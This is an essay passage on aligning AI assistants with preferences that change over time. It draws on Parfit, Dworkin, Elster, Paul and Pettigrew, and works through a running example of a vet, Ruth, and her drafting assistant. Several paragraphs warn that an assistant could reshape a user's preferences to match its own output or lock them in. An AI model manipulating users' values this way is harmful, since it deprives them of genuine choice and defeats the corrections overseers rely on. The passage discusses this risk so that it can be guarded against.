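In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit asked whether past desires still count. He distinguished desires that a person wants fulfilled only if she still has them from desires without that condition. A person who wants to swim this evening usually wants to only if she still feels like it then. But Parfit imagined that when young he had wanted to be a poet, whether or not he kept wanting it, and that he later lost the desire. If all of a person's desires count equally whenever they occur, he has some reason to write poems he no longer cares to write, which most people find hard to believe. Brandt gave a blunter example of a six-year-old who decides he would like to spend his fiftieth birthday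 on a roller coaster, which nobody planning his life for him would arrange.

Carroll and colleagues apply the poet example to AI. An assistant that counts only Derek's early ambition will push him into a life of poetry and keep him there, no matter how much he comes to dislike it.

Past wishes are harder to dismiss when the later self has lost some of the earlier one's abilities. Ronald Dworkin, in *Life's Dominion* (1993), discussed Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease who seemed thoroughly happy. Suppose she had signed a document years before, refusing treatment for any other serious illness if she developed dementia. Dworkin thought doctors should honour it, because it expressed her view of what her whole life was for. Rebecca Dresser replied in 1995 that the woman the doctors would be treating enjoys her days and has interests of her own. Developers rarely face so stark a case, but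 Parfit's distinction between conditional and unconditional wishes is still useful. If Ruth once told an owner that she would always give the odds at the start, her wish to keep that promise wasn't conditional on her mood, and the assistant should remind her of it even if she now prefers to wait.

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster worried about how present preferences came about, using the example of the fox who can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour. Elster called such preferences adaptive. They form in response to what is out of reach, without the person noticing, unlike desires that a person deliberately trains herself to have. If Ruth has stopped asking for drafts that mention a specialist because the nearest specialist's office closed, her present answers understate how much she would value them. The developer can test this by making the option available again, at least in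 a mock-up, and seeing whether her old preference returns.

Donald Bruckner (2009) argued that many adaptive preferences are rational. People sensibly come to like what they can have, and he thinks such a preference deserves respect if the person endorses it. That seems right for Ruth, who may be glad to have become good at explaining what her own clinic can do. His argument is less reassuring when the assistant itself determines her options, because she may endorse the narrower set for the same reason she adapted to it.

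L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) argues that some experiences, such as having a child, teach people something they couldn't have known beforehand and also change what they care about most. A person can't imagine having the later preferences, so she can't weigh them properly in advance. Paul suggests that she might decide by asking whether she wants to discover who she would become. Elizabeth Harman (2015) replied that people can rely on the testimony of those who have been through the experience. Testimony helps, but it is better evidence of how such choices usually turn out than of how one will turn out for a particular person. A vet who has never lost an animal of her own could ask colleagues who have, and so could the developer, but neither should claim to know what the vet would want afterwards. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* cites Paul for the warning that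 an AI which holds people to their current values may keep them from the experiences that would have changed them.

Richard Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), proposed that a person should choose what does best on a weighted average of the values of her past, present and future selves. Suppose stating the odds at the start is worth 4 to Ruth's past self, -1 to her present self and 1 to her future self. With weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, the total is 0.8 - 0.5 + 0.3, or 0.6, so the assistant should state the odds at the start. If the past self gets no weight, the present self 0.7 and the future self 0.3, the total is -0.4, so the assistant should wait.

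So the result depends heavily on the weight given to each self, and her selves may disagree about those weights as well. The method also needs a common scale for comparing how much each self cares. An AI assistant that can affect which future self she becomes could also raise the total by producing one that values whatever the assistant already does. A developer who uses the method should estimate the future self from people the assistant hasn't influenced.

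None of these positions works in every case, but together they support a workable default. When a decision can be undone, the developer should follow the person's present preferences, because she can still object. Her past preferences should count when she made a commitment that she meant to keep even if her mood changed. Predictions about what she will want later are reasons to warn her or to keep an option open. When a decision can't be undone, the developer should look for an option that her past, present and future selves could all accept, even if each would prefer a different one.

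### Keeping the target open to revision

A developer who expects preferences to change can start by giving every answer an expiry date, using the expected-loss calculation to set it. After one session, the developer estimated that stating the odds is worth 2 minutes per message to Ruth, with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose her real preference changes at random by about half a minute each month. After n months, the standard deviation is √(1 + 0.25n). The expected loss starts at 0.01 minutes per message and reaches 0.06 after a little under five months. If 0.06 is the most the developer will accept, it should ask her again by then. The answer about the sign-off may never need to expire.

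Some events should bring the date forward. Li and colleagues also followed 160 real people for 13 weeks. Participants described something new they planned to do and rated six preferences it might affect, then rated them again two weeks later. After 17.5% of the 470 events that took place, between two and five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. That figure includes ordinary wavering. If each rating had a 13% chance of moving that far at random, about as many events would have met that threshold. Even so, a new job or a bereavement is an easy signal to watch for, and because related preferences tended to move together, the developer should ask about the whole group.

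Ruth's corrections can also signal that her preference has changed. Suppose a developer asks her again whenever she rewrites at least four of ten drafts. If she normally rewrites 10% of the assistant's drafts, this will happen by chance only about 1% of the time. If her preference has shifted so that she would rewrite 40%, the rule will catch the change in the first ten drafts about 62% of the time. A developer who asked again after every correction would mostly be reacting to chance variation.

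Corrections can't catch every problem, because a person won't correct an assistant that has shifted her preferences to match its output. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* simulates people who keep using an assistant as long as it matches their own values, even when those shared values no longer fit the world around them. Ruth and her assistant could agree about messages that owners have come to hate. The expiry date should therefore apply even when Ruth seems satisfied, and the developer should also check with owners.

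Asking again may not be enough either. Carroll and colleagues point out that if an AI has locked in someone's preferences, that person may state the same ones again when the developer retrains. The repeat session should therefore include the kinds of drafts the assistant stopped writing months ago, with fresh examples of how owners received them.

All of this works only if the developer can act on a new answer. The developer should store the original answers with their wording, context and dates, so that it can rebuild the target with a different weighting if the diagnosis changes. Keeping one person's preferences out of the main model also helps. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy leave the language models unchanged and learn about users in a separate network of about 100,000 parameters, which runs in milliseconds on an ordinary processor. Replacing a network that small is far easier than removing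 what a large model learned in training.

The person should also be able to start a revision without waiting for the developer. Ruth needs to see in plain words which preferences the assistant is acting on, such as "wait for the owner to ask about survival odds". She should be able to change them without giving a reason, and learn when the change takes effect. European data protection law requires withdrawing consent to be as easy as giving it, which is a fair standard here too.

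A right to revise needs a qualification in cases like Alice's. She asked the assistant to hold her to a decision against her own later wishes, as Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast. She can't bind herself if any later request cancels the instruction at once, but she would be trapped if no request could ever cancel it. The developer can ask her at the start how she wants to be able to cancel it. Ruth, for example, might tell the assistant to hold any message she writes after ten at night until the next morning, and agree that she can cancel the rule on any day, but only before dinner.
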